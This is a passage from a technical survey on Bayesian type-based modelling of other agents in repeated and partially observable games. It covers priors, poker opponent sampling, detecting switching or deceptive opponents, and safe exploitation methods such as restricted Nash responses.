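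A bad estimate can make the true type assign zero probability to an action the player took, which would permanently rule out the true type. To prevent this, each type assigns at least a small probability to every action.

They tested the method in a foraging game in which agents on a grid collect items. Each agent and item has a level. To collect an item, agents must stand next to it and load it at the same time, and their levels must add up to at least the item's level. Each of the other agents has one of four types. Two are leader types, which choose their own targets, and two are follower types, which go after the item they think another agent would choose. Each type has three parameters: the agent's level and the radius and angle of its field of view. The planning agent can see the whole grid.

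With the correct parameters for the true type, the agent completed 98 percent of games on a 10-by-10 grid with one partner and 79 percent on a 15-by-15 grid with two. With random parameters that it never revised, it completed 71 and 41 percent, respectively. Its wrong predictions often made it repeat useless actions endlessly.

Albrecht and Stone compared three ways to revise the estimates. The table shows the average time per revision and the average belief in the true type at the end of a game on the smaller grid.

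| How the agent sets the parameters | Seconds per revision | Final belief in the true type |
|---|---|---|
| Random values, never revised | – | 0.314 |
| Adjust them to make the latest action more probable | 0.03 | 0.313 |
| Keep an approximate distribution over each parameter | 0.05 | 0.401 |
| Search for the values that best explain the whole history | 1 | 0.482 |
| Correct values from the start | – | 0.975 |

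With every method, the agent ended a game with more than 90 percent of its belief, on average, in a single type. Its average belief in the true type was below one half for all three revision methods, so it was often almost certain of a wrong type.

The search over the whole history completed the most games, although its estimates of the individual parameters were less accurate than those of the second method. It more often found the right combination of values, which the planner needed to predict what a partner could see and lift. Revising one type per step worked about as well as revising all four and took a quarter of the computation. It worked best to favour the types whose estimates had been changing the most, while still trying the others sometimes. Choosing according to the current belief did worse, because the belief often settled on certain types too early.

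Continuous parameters also fall outside Kalai and Lehrer's theorem about correct predictions. Suppose a player goes left with a fixed probability δ, and the agent spreads its belief smoothly over all values from 0 to 1. In endless play, the share of left moves is certain to approach δ. The agent gives this outcome zero probability, as it does for any single value, so the theorem doesn't apply. The agent's estimate can still approach δ, which is enough to predict the next move well.

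### How much the prior matters

The agent also needs a prior over its set of types. Designers often give every type the same probability, expecting the evidence to correct any error within a few moves. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, tested this in 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each. Each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4, without ties. Both players have the same favorite outcome in 21 of the games, and their favorite outcomes differ in the other 57.

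One player used HBA, the standard type-based algorithm. Its set of ten types contained the other player's true type and nine random ones from one of the generators. The researchers ran each game ten times against each of three kinds of opponent. One was a randomly generated type, which played for 100 rounds. The other two tried to learn HBA's behaviour from how often it chose each action, and played for 10,000 rounds. For these two, the researchers used only the 48 games in which no single action was always best for the learner.

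They compared ten priors. One was uniform, and another put almost all the probability on a random half of the types. Four weighted each type by how well the game would go if HBA played optimally against it, and four came from a linear program that minimises the expected loss from planning for the wrong type. The "utility" prior, for example, sets

P(θ) ∝ U(θ)¹⁰

where U(θ) is what HBA would earn against type θ in the first five rounds. A type that would let HBA earn 15 points gets about nine times the probability of one that would let it earn 12.

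HBA often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and in most cases within 20. Yet the prior could still significantly affect its long-run average payoff, because different priors led to different opening moves, and the other player's reactions to those moves could change the rest of the game.

Planning further ahead could either weaken or strengthen the effect of the prior. With a long enough planning horizon, HBA could detect a mistaken opening and correct its course. But a moderate increase in the horizon sometimes made the prior more important. Suppose two types both cooperate next round but differ in how long they would punish a defection. An agent that plans one round ahead predicts the same behaviour from both, so its prior over them doesn't affect its move. An agent that plans five rounds ahead may defect if it expects the more forgiving type and cooperate if it expects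 the other. If it mistakenly defects against the less forgiving type, five rounds may be too few to plan a way back to cooperation.

The utility prior consistently raised HBA's own payoff compared with the uniform prior. A prior that favoured types with high payoffs for the other player consistently raised that player's payoff, the total payoff and the fairness of the result. None of the priors contained information about the opponent's true type. Albrecht and colleagues compare the effect to optimism, because HBA starts by playing as if a good result is possible with this opponent and soon corrects its belief if that is wrong. The random prior made no consistent difference, so concentrating the belief on fewer types is not enough by itself.

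In these games every action was visible and the true type was always in the set. The prior probably matters more when actions are hidden and identifying the type takes up much of a short episode, because it then guides a larger share of the agent's moves.

### Weighing a sample of poker strategies

In poker, a type set almost never contains the opponent's exact strategy, because the action probabilities at each decision point can take any value. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper first presented at a conference in 2005, deal with this by sampling. Before a match, their program draws a fixed number of complete strategies β₁, β₂, …, β_K from a prior. After a set of hands O, it gives sample k the weight

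wₖ = P(O | βₖ) / [ P(O | β₁) + … + P(O | β_K) ]

P(O | βₖ) is the probability of everything the program saw if the opponent plays βₖ. After a fold, the program sums the probabilities over all the cards the opponent could have held, as in the Kuhn poker example.

The program then plays the Bayesian best response, which is the strategy with the highest expected payoff when the opponent uses each sample with probability wₖ. The earlier calculation for the Queen did the same with two types. The program computes its response at the start of each hand, counting only that hand's payoff, so it gives no value to information that would help in later hands.

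Southey and colleagues tested this in Leduc hold'em, a six-card game they designed with two rounds of betting. The program drew 1,000 sample strategies, then played 200 hands against an opponent drawn separately from the same prior. Even though the opponent's strategy was practically never in the sample, the program won more than Vexbot, a leading program that models opponents by counting their actions. Vexbot's model could predict that the opponent always had a winning hand, and Vexbot would then fold so often that it never saw the evidence against that prediction.

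Against an opponent that played an equilibrium strategy, one of the 1,000 sampled strategies outweighed all the others after fewer than 20 hands. From then on, the program was in effect responding only to that strategy, which was not the opponent's.

For Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁸ states, the researchers used a prior based on expert knowledge. It generates a complete strategy from ten numbers, such as how often a player bluffs and how strong a hand it needs to raise. Five of the numbers describe the opponent, and the other five describe what the opponent believes about the program. Evidence from one situation therefore affects predictions in others, which is essential because the program almost never meets the same situation twice. Using Thompson sampling instead of the Bayesian best response, the program did about as well as Vexbot, with a small lead late in the 200 hands.

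### Two ways to lose the true strategy

A model of an opponent is consistent if it approaches the opponent's true strategy as the number of games grows, whichever strategies the method sampled. Ganzfried proves that the Bayesian best response isn't consistent, even in rock-paper-scissors, where nothing is hidden after each game.

In the first proof, the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The three samples are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The model is always a weighted average of the samples, so its probability for rock never rises above 0.5, far below the true 0.8, however long the match lasts.

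The error is harmless against this opponent, though, because paper is the best response both to the true strategy and to the sample the weights settle on, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the agent expects to score 0.3 per game on average but actually scores 0.7.

In the second proof, the true strategy is an average of the samples, but the method still loses it. The opponent plays each move with probability one third. After t games, each move has come up about t/3 times, so the weight of a sample (x₁, x₂, x₃) is proportional to

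(x₁ · x₂ · x₃)^(t/3)

The sample with the largest product therefore ends up with all the weight. The last three columns give the weights if the agent sees each move equally often.

| Sample | Product | At the start | After 30 games | After 300 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.032 | 0.333 | 0.655 | 0.998 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.018 | 0.333 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.030 | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.002 |

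At the start, the average of the three samples is exactly the opponent's true strategy. The evidence then makes the model worse, because Bayes' rule weights each sample by the probability that it alone produced all the games, and gives no probability to a blend of several.

Here too the agent loses nothing, because every reply to this opponent earns zero on average. But it would lose on average to a slightly different opponent that plays (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), exactly halfway between the second and third samples. The weights still move to the first sample, which isn't part of that blend, although its odds against the third sample take around 240 games to reach 100 to 1. The best response to the first sample is scissors, which loses 0.1 per game against the real opponent, while paper would win 0.1.

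More samples reduce the problem, because one of them is more likely to be close to the truth. But Ganzfried points out that the number needed for good play may grow exponentially with the size of the game tree.

### Estimating the whole strategy

Ganzfried's remedy is to search the full space of strategies for the most probable one. The method describes the opponent's strategy by one number y_r for each sequence r of actions that the opponent can take. This is the product of the probabilities that the opponent gives to the actions in the sequence. The numbers can't be negative, and they must fit together: at each decision point, the values for the possible next actions must add up to the value of the sequence that led there. After each hand, the agent looks for the valid strategy that maximises

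Σ_r (α_r − 1) · log y_r + Σ_t log( Σ_r∈o(ℓₜ) q_r · y_r )

The first part is the prior, whose constants α_r set how strongly it pulls the estimate towards particular strategies. The second part has one term for each hand t. Each term adds up the courses of play that fit what the agent saw, as given by the observability function o, and weights each course by the relative probability q_r of its cards.

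Suppose the agent in Kuhn poker checks with the Queen and folds to a bet. This hand adds the term

log( ½ · y(bet with King) + ½ · y(bet with Jack) )

If the agent calls instead and sees a Jack, the hand adds log y(bet with Jack). In the experiment every α_r is 2, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary observation of each action. For example, if the agent has seen the opponent bet three times and check five times with a Jack after a check, it estimates from these hands that the probability of a bet is (3 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.4.

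The search is practical because the quantity to maximise is concave as long as no α_r is below 1, so it has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck. The logarithm of a weighted sum is concave, and so is a sum of concave functions. The algorithm repeatedly takes a step uphill and then moves to the nearest valid strategy. The estimate approaches the true strategy if the agent keeps collecting observations that identify it, as explained in the earlier section on observations.

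The agent plays a best response to the most probable strategy. Early in a match, responding to the average over all strategies would earn more in expectation, but that average is much harder to compute.

To test the method, Ganzfried drew 100 Kuhn poker opponents from the prior and played 3,000 hands against each. The sampling methods had ten strategies each. The table gives the average expected profit per hand at the end of the matches.

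| Strategy | Profit per hand |
|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 0.576 |
| Ganzfried's method | 0.573 |
| Bayesian best response | 0.557 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.547 |
| Best response to the most probable sample | 0.537 |
| Best equilibrium strategy | 0.173 |

Ganzfried's method overtook the sampling methods within the first hundred hands. The equilibrium strategy earned far less than all of them, even though Ganzfried chose the most profitable equilibrium against each opponent, which a real player couldn't do. Against a perfect opponent, the first player loses 0.056 per hand on average, so even 0.173 means the opponents made many mistakes.

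Modelling the opponent at all brought a much larger gain than modelling it consistently. With only ten samples, the Bayesian best response earned 97 percent of the maximum. But Kuhn poker is an easy case, since the second player acts at most once per hand and has only six decision points. The test also matched the method's assumptions, because the opponents came from the known prior and never changed their strategies.

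The method can't be applied directly to a game like the two-predator hunt. It needs many repetitions of the same game and a separate number for every sequence of actions at every decision point. A 50-step hunt with millions of possible observations would require far too many of these numbers. With more than two players, the quantity to maximise contains products of unknowns and is no longer concave.

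### When a wrong set is good enough

The first rock-paper-scissors example suggests that a designer should aim for types that lead the agent to the right actions, even if the types aren't correct. According to the survey by Albrecht and Stone, the planner of Barrett and colleagues could perform well in the visible pursuit game without the partners' true types, as long as its set included similar enough ones. The planner of Schwartz and colleagues did worse when the true policy was missing from its set.

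Albrecht and colleagues analyse the question for games in which the agent only has to complete a task. They compare two versions of the same game, one in which the agent always knows the other players' true types and one in which it relies on its beliefs about the types in its set. The other players behave the same way in both versions, so any difference comes from the agent's choices.

The worst outcome is an endless loop. Suppose the task is to choose the same action as the other player, who alternates left, right, left, right. If the agent's only type predicts right, left, right, left, the agent chooses the wrong action every time and always expects to succeed on the next move. Albrecht and colleagues call a set of types that leads to such a loop critical. The failures in the foraging game with wrong parameters were also loops of this kind.

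The agent could instead have two other wrong types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each predicts only about half of the player's moves correctly over the whole game. But both correctly predict that the player will go right on the second move, so the agent completes the task by then whatever it believes about the two types.

Albrecht and colleagues call a type set optimal if the uncertain agent is at least as likely as the informed one to finish within any given number of steps. They prove that this holds if a probabilistic bisimulation connects the two versions of the game. This is a way to sort the game's states into groups such that:

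- finished states are never in the same group as unfinished ones;
- from any two states in the same group, one in each version, the game has the same probability of moving to each group next.

Both versions start in the same state. Applying the second condition one step at a time shows that they have the same probability of being in each group after any number of steps, so they are equally likely to have finished by any given time.

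The agents don't need to take the same actions. Suppose the informed agent passes an obstacle on the left, while the uncertain agent makes a wrong prediction and so passes it on the right. If both routes take three steps and nothing else depends on the choice, the designer can put the matching positions in the same group, and the wrong prediction does no harm.

Efficient algorithms can check for such a grouping, but they need the true types, so a designer can only run them before play, against behaviours that the real player might have. They also check only whether a task is completed in a fully visible game, not payoffs in general. To avoid critical sets without knowing the true types, Albrecht and colleagues suggest including a type that learns. If its model is sure to become correct eventually, the belief shifts towards it and the agent escapes the loop.

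### Rejecting types during play

The agent can't tell from its beliefs that the whole set is wrong. Beliefs add up to one, so a belief of 0.99 in a type means only that the other types explain the evidence much worse. Albrecht and colleagues therefore developed a statistical test of whether the actions the agent has observed look like actions a given type would produce, without comparing that type with the others.

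In one of their examples, a player has three possible actions, and a type predicts their probabilities at each of five steps:

| Step | Predicted probabilities | Observed action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | Second | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | First | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | Third | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | Third | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | Second | 0.50 |

No single action rules out the type, because the type gave each one a positive probability. The score, one of three that the researchers used, divides the probability of the observed action by that of the most likely action. It averages 0.47 here, while a player of this type would average about 0.81.

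To decide whether such a gap could be due to chance, the agent does the following:

1. After each real action, draw an action from the type for the same history, and add it to a simulated sequence. Do the same for 50 more sequences.
2. Compute how far the score of the real sequence is from that of the first simulated sequence, averaged over the game so far.
3. Compute the same difference for each of the other 50 sequences, and fit a curve to the results. The curve may lean to one side, because the differences often do early in a game.
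4. Divide the height of the curve at the real difference by its height at the peak. If the result is below 0.01, reject the type.

The agent can apply the same test to its whole belief by treating the weighted mixture of types as a single type. If it keeps rejecting its types, it can switch to another set or to a cautious strategy that limits its losses.

Albrecht and colleagues first tried the test on players that ignore everyone else and act according to a random list of probabilities. They ran 1,000 games of 10,000 steps for each setting. The agent's hypothesis was correct in half of the games and was a different random player in the rest. Accuracy, the share of steps at which the test was right, was often close to 100 percent with two, ten or 20 possible actions. It averaged 90 percent even with ten simulated sequences instead of 50, and using 100 brought little or no further improvement.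 Each update took less than ten milliseconds.

A score that only compared how often each action occurred overall was very poor at detecting wrong types, because all of these random players use each action about equally often in the long run. Adding either of the other scores fixed this problem, although one of the combinations needed much more evidence when there were many actions.

The test was less reliable with players that respond to others. With the types from the three generators, it generally kept correct hypotheses but had mixed success in rejecting wrong ones. Two decision trees may differ only in their response to moves that the planning agent never makes, and the test can't distinguish them because it uses only what happens in the game. When the planning agent acted at random, it reached more situations where such differences show, and accuracy improved significantly, especially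 for the decision trees. Accuracy remained relatively low for the neural networks, partly because some of them had almost identical action probabilities.

The test also assumes that the agent sees the other player's actions and knows the history behind them. In a partially observable game, the agent often can't do either. It could instead compare its own observations with those its particles predict, but a poor match might then mean that its estimate of the state is wrong rather than that the true type is missing from its set.

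## Players that change or deceive, and limits on losses

A statistical test can show that no type in the set fits the other player, but not why. The player's policy may be missing from the set, or the player may have switched between types in it. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, one type always plays A, the other always plays B, and the player's type is redrawn at every step, with probability one half for each. Once the agent has seen both actions, the product posterior, which multiplies the probabilities of all observed actions under each type, is zero for both types. It can't be normalized, so the agent has no belief to plan with.

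The failure is harder to notice when types randomise. With the types that go left 80 and 20 percent of the time, the odds in favour of the left-leaning type are about a trillion to one after 20 more left moves than right moves. If the player then switches to the other type, the belief returns to even odds only after 20 more right moves than left moves, which takes about 33 steps on average. A whole hunt lasts at most 50 steps.

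### Adding evidence instead of multiplying it

Albrecht and colleagues' remedy is the sum posterior, which adds the probabilities of the observed actions:

Pr(θ | Hₜ) = β · P(θ) · [ π(a₀ | H₀, θ) + π(a₁ | H₁, θ) + … + π(aₜ₋₁ | Hₜ₋₁, θ) ]

An impossible action now adds zero to the sum instead of erasing the evidence from earlier actions. If the always-A and always-B types start with equal priors and the agent has seen 53 A's and 47 B's, its beliefs are 0.53 and 0.47. In the long run they approach the true probabilities of one half.

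But the sum posterior can fail when the player never switches. Suppose the player always plays A, and the second type plays A or B with equal probability. After t steps, the sums are t for the true type and t/2 for the other, so the beliefs stay at 2/3 and 1/3. The correct values are 1 and 0, which the product posterior approaches quickly. Similarly, with the left- and right-leaning types, if the player is left-leaning, the belief in that type settles at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 instead of approaching 1.

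Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to the correct probabilities if overlap and randomness both go to zero on average as the game continues. Overlap is positive when more than one type could have produced the observed action. Randomness measures how random the types' own choices are. In the example with 2/3 and 1/3, the overlap is 0.75 and the randomness is 0.5, on scales from 0 to 1. Types that learn by trial and error can meet the randomness condition, because they usually explore less and less. The honest and bluffing poker players don't meet the overlap condition, because both bet with a King.

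With several other players, the sum posterior can also miss correlations between their types. Suppose two players are each always-A or always-B, but never the same type. The sum posterior gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter, including the two that never occur. A third version, the correlated posterior, keeps one sum for each combination and learns the correct probabilities under the same conditions, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players.

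Even when its conditions hold, the sum posterior learns how often each type occurs over the whole game, which may be a poor predictor of the player's current type. If a player plays A for 90 steps and then only B, the belief in always-B is still only 10 percent ten steps after the switch.

### Letting old evidence fade

An agent that needs to know a player's current type can keep multiplying its beliefs by the probability each type gives to the latest move, while giving older moves less weight. Before each update, it raises its belief in each type to a power slightly below one, such as 0.9, and rescales. With 0.9, a move from ten steps ago counts about a third as much as a new one, and all past moves together never outweigh ten new ones. A belief that reaches zero still stays at zero, so each type has to give every action at least a small probability.

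The agent can also include switching in its model. In the POMDP built from the game, the other player's type never changes. The designer can replace this rule with a small probability of switching, say 5 percent per step between the left- and right-leaning types. The agent's belief in the left-leaning type then never rises above about 98 percent, however many left moves it sees in a row. From there, two right moves lower it to 43 percent. This also causes false alarms, because any two consecutive moves by a left-leaning player have a 4 percent chance of both going right, and the agent then briefly prepares for the wrong type.

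Switching can also help a particle filter recover the true type after losing it. Changing a particle's type leaves its state and history unchanged, so the particle stays consistent with the rules of the game.

A third option is to detect when the player changes and start again. The agent could apply the statistical test from the previous section to recent moves only, and reset its belief when the current type fails the test. A short window detects a change sooner but gives the test less evidence. Davies, Tian and Wang (2020), in *Learning to Model Opponent Learning (Student Abstract)*, point out that methods which learn a new response after each detected change need the opponent's strategy to stay fixed while they learn. These methods therefore never have time to learn a response to a player that changes a little in every game.

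### Checking predictions against results

An agent can also use an expert algorithm, which chooses among a fixed set of strategies, called experts, based on each one's past payoffs. Expert algorithms need no model of the other player, but past payoffs can mislead when that player adapts.

*E-HBA* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) illustrates this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The opponent cooperates only if the agent has cooperated in each of the last four rounds. The agent has two experts, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Suppose a player scores 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The cooperating expert then scores 0 for four rounds and 3 per round after that. The agent has to follow it for seven rounds in a row before its average exceeds the 1 per round from defecting, so an expert algorithm that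 switches sooner will prefer defection.

E-HBA corrects the past averages with predictions from types. It gives the expert algorithm the value

(1 − C) · (average past payoff) + C · (predicted future payoff)

for each expert, where C is the agent's confidence in its types. Suppose the agent has tried cooperation for only three rounds, so the averages are 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection. If its types describe the opponent correctly, it predicts 1.8 per round for cooperation over the next ten rounds and 1 for defection. With C at 0.8, cooperation scores 1.44 and defection 1. A prediction only three rounds ahead would still favour defection.

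E-HBA calculates this confidence by averaging the score from the earlier statistical test example over time and over types, weighted by belief. This measure is crude because a type that gives every action the same probability always scores 1, even though it doesn't help predict which action the player will choose.

In tests on the same 78 two-player games as the study of priors, E-HBA could significantly improve several well-known expert algorithms when its set of types included the opponent's type or a similar one. Otherwise it performed about as well as the algorithm alone. However, the payoffs it falls back on are averages over the whole past, so they too adjust slowly to a change late in the game.

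### Players that learn and reason

Some players change in a direction the agent can predict. A player that learns from its results will move towards a better reply to what the agent does, so the agent can try to work out that reply before the player finds it. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, do this by simulation. Before play, they train the agent against a variety of opponents, and use the records to learn a model of the environment and a basic model of how opponents act. During play, their method, MBOM, repeats these steps:

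1. Adjust the basic opponent model to fit the actions the real opponent has just taken.
2. Simulate games in which the agent responds to this model, and search for the opponent's best replies.
3. Train a copy of the model on those replies. The copy represents an opponent that has reasoned one step further.
4. Repeat from the second step to get higher levels.
5. Mix the levels by Bayes' rule according to how well each fits the opponent's actions, with recent actions counting more.

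They tested it in a simulated football game, with the agent as goalkeeper and the opponent as shooter. Some shooters never changed, some kept learning, and some also predicted the goalkeeper's actions. The table gives the goalkeeper's win rate in percent. PPO is a standard learning algorithm with no opponent model, and Meta-MAPG trains an agent in advance to update quickly against learning opponents.

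| Method | Fixed shooter | Learning shooter | Reasoning shooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40.6 | 21.5 | 25.8 |
| Meta-MAPG | 44.4 | 36.6 | 31.1 |
| MBOM | 59.5 | 51.3 | 64.2 |

Without the simulated levels, the method did about as well against fixed opponents but worse against the other two kinds, so the extra reasoning seems to help mainly against players that change. But the agent sees the state and the opponent's actions, and it retrains its opponent models during play. An agent with fixed weights would need the different levels in its type set before play, as in the driving and pursuit games of Schwartz and colleagues.

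Davies and colleagues instead use a network that remembers a summary of each episode and uses these summaries to track how the opponent changes between episodes. In a game where a defender must keep an attacker away from a goal the defender can't identify, the network predicted the attacker's actions better than a version that ignored the attacker's learning. The defender was still training its own policy at the time. The network also learned from complete records of earlier opponents' training, so it might not recognise a player that learns in a different way.

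### Bait

An opponent can also change its play on purpose. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes an opponent that shows an apparent weakness at first, waits for the agent to exploit it, and then exploits the agent's response. According to *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024), existing methods are often vulnerable to such deception.

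Matching pennies shows when this is useful. Two players each pick heads or tails, and the agent wins one unit if the picks match and loses one if they differ. The agent's type set contains a player that picks heads 80 percent of the time and one that picks tails 80 percent of the time. The opponent picks heads ten times. The agent can only guess in the first round, but it picks heads in the next nine and wins them all. The opponent then switches to tails. The agent's belief takes ten rounds to return to even odds, and the agent loses all ten.

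So far the opponent has lost nine units and won ten, a net gain of only one. But if it offers the bait while the stake is one unit and switches when the stake rises to three, it wins 30. Bait is most dangerous in games where an opponent can look weak when the stakes are low and save its real strategy for when they are high, as in poker, where the pots vary in size.

If the agent forgets old observations faster, it recovers sooner after a deceptive opponent starts exploiting it, but the opponent also needs less time to mislead it. If the agent always plays a best response to its belief and the opponent knows the updating rule, the opponent can predict almost every move. The agent therefore needs a limit on how much its response can lose, because a better belief update can't fix this problem.

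### The price of a limit

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. Its equilibrium strategy is to pick heads half the time, which earns zero on average against any opponent. An agent can compromise by playing the best response to its belief about the opponent with probability λ and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much less this earns than the best response to the opponent's actual strategy. Suppose the agent believes that the opponent always picks heads. If the belief is correct, the compromise earns λ on average, which is 1 − λ less than the best response. If the opponent always picks tails, the compromise earns −λ and the best response would earn 1, a shortfall of 1 + λ.

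In this game, any strategy that earns at least λ against heads loses at least λ against tails, because it must pick heads with probability at least (1 + λ)/2.

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the agent's model predicts that the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to always play paper. The table compares this with three more cautious strategies.

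| Probabilities of rock, paper and scissors | Average if the model is right | Average against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (equilibrium) | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| 1/9, 7/9, 1/9 | 0.17 | −0.67 |
| 0, 1, 0 (best response) | 0.25 | −1 |

The third strategy plays paper two thirds of the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. If the model is right, the second strategy earns as much as the third, which is two thirds of the best response's profit. But it carries only half the third strategy's risk, or one third of the best response's. The second strategy drops scissors, which loses to the opponent's favourite move, and keeps rock, which beats the scissors that would punish so much paper.

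### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, give a general way to find such strategies. They assume that the opponent follows the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play whatever hurts the agent most. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a new game that starts with a chance move. With probability p, the players enter a copy of the original game in which the opponent has to follow the model. Otherwise, they enter a copy in which the opponent can play anything. Only the opponent knows which copy they are in. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this new game is the restricted Nash response.

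In the rock-paper-scissors example, this response is the equilibrium strategy if p is below 2/3, the second strategy in the table if p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper if p is above 8/9. Johanson and colleagues prove that for any p above zero, no strategy with the same limit on its worst-case loss earns more against the model than this response.

Restricted Nash responses were developed because full best responses did so badly in Texas hold'em when the model of the opponent was wrong. Winnings were measured in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player that always folds loses 750 on this scale. The best response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 against A60 but lost 701 against another weak program, A80. An approximate equilibrium strategy lost to none of the seven programs it faced, but it won only 93 against A60. Restricted Nash responses could greatly reduce the worst-case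 loss while winning only slightly less against the modeled opponent.

The method takes a lot of data and computation. Johanson and colleagues typically used five million hands to build each model and less than a day of computing to solve for each response. Whenever the model changes, the agent has to solve the whole game again. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) adds that the response can fit the model too closely. A later version, the data biased response, sets a separate p for each decision point, so the agent can rely less on the model where data is sparse.

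### Checking each strategy before playing it

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses restricted responses during a match in small poker games. The agent counts how often the opponent chooses each action in each kind of situation. It treats a difference from equilibrium play as real only when the evidence is strong, and then assumes the smallest difference that fits the data. It solves for responses with several values of p and computes how much a perfect opponent could win against each complete strategy. It plays a strategy only if this worst-case loss is within a set budget. A wrong model can reduce the agent's profit, but it can't push the expected loss over the budget, even if the opponent is deceiving the agent.

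In Leduc hold'em, against 24 scripted opponents, this agent eventually gained 6.2 times as much per hand as one that waited for proof that exploitation was profitable before exploiting. The waiting agent never exploited any of the 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread over many situations. A simple mixture of best response and equilibrium, with the same model and the same p, had a worst-case loss of 2.04 chips per hand, compared with a budget of 0.15. In a larger version of the game, short matches gave the agent too little evidence to confirm many weaknesses, so it had little to exploit.

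Limits on losses also need to cover moves that test an opponent. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) sets a fixed limit on worst-case losses for every strategy the agent plays, including those it chooses only to learn about an opponent whose cards it often doesn't see.

Losses can still add up under a per-hand limit. With a limit of 0.15 chips per hand, an agent could lose 120 chips on average over 800 hands against an opponent that always finds the best counter-strategy.

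### Risking only what the opponent has given away

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) uses a stricter rule. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), the agent tracks the gifts it has received through the opponent's mistakes and never risks an expected payoff below the value of the game, which is the average payoff an equilibrium strategy guarantees.

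Suppose the agent in Kuhn poker plays an equilibrium strategy that always bets with the King and never with the Queen. If the agent bets when the opponent holds the Jack, the agent must have the King, so the opponent loses two units by calling and only one by folding. This deal comes up in one hand out of six, so an opponent who always calls with the Jack gives away a sixth of a unit per hand on average. After 12 hands, the agent has about two units to risk on exploiting the opponent.

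An agent can safely risk only its expected gains, not its actual winnings. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays the equilibrium strategy has a one-third chance of winning a unit in the first game. If it then risks that unit by playing paper, an opponent who anticipates this will play scissors and win it back. When the first game is a loss or a draw, nothing makes up for this, so the agent loses a third of a unit on average over the two games. Hidden cards also make gifts, the expected gains from an opponent's mistakes, harder to calculate. After a fold, the agent has to assume that the opponent held whichever card makes the fold the smallest mistake.

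The rule can prevent exploitation altogether. In rock-paper-scissors, every move earns the opponent zero on average against the equilibrium strategy, so even an opponent that always plays rock gives no gifts. The agent could profit only by taking a risk first. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) relaxes the rule slightly. It combines equilibrium play with a learning algorithm and proves that an agent can exploit weak strategies in repeated zero-sum games with essentially no expected risk.

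### Greedy when sure, cautious when not

GSCU ("greedy when sure and conservative when uncertain"), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains its policies before play. During play, it estimates the opponent's policy and switches between a greedy policy that exploits this estimate and a conservative one. It doesn't compute a worst case for every response or solve the game again after each new observation. But while it uses the greedy policy, nothing limits how much a deceptive opponent can win from it, so it depends on switching to the conservative policy soon enough. Ge and colleagues count GSCU among the methods that exploit opponents robustly but don't effectively combine this with safety.

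Ge and colleagues also argue that the usual standard of safety is too strict for large games, where even a strategy that ignores the opponent's weaknesses is only an approximate equilibrium and can itself be exploited. They propose requiring only that adapting not make the agent easier to exploit.

### Why the guarantees don't extend to teammates

In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent that hurts the agent most also earns the most for itself. The worst case is therefore a realistic opponent, and an equilibrium strategy protects against it. Ganzfried notes that restricted Nash responses and similar methods are specific to these games.

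In the two-predator hunt, the worst possible partner never helps catch anything. Every strategy then earns the planning agent zero, so a limit on worst-case losses rules out none of them. In the driving game, the worst case is a driver who tries to crash into the agent even though the crash harms that driver too. The agent's safest response might be to keep away from everyone and never reach its destination.

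An equilibrium strategy isn't a safe alternative either. In Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's coordination game, both of the best outcomes are equilibria, and players who aim for different ones incur the penalty. A player also can't rely on gifts, because a teammate's mistake lowers the whole team's payoff and leaves no extra winnings to risk.

Some results cover these games, but with weaker guarantees. Li and colleagues' general bounds also hold when interests partly agree, with the best worst-case strategy as the cautious alternative. But the possible loss from caution grows with the gap between the highest payoff and the guaranteed one, and in the hunt that gap is the entire reward. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the restricted Nash idea to more players and other payoffs by assuming that each player follows its model with some probability and otherwise plays a best response. This lets the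 agent hedge against errors in its models, but it has no value of the game to fall back on.

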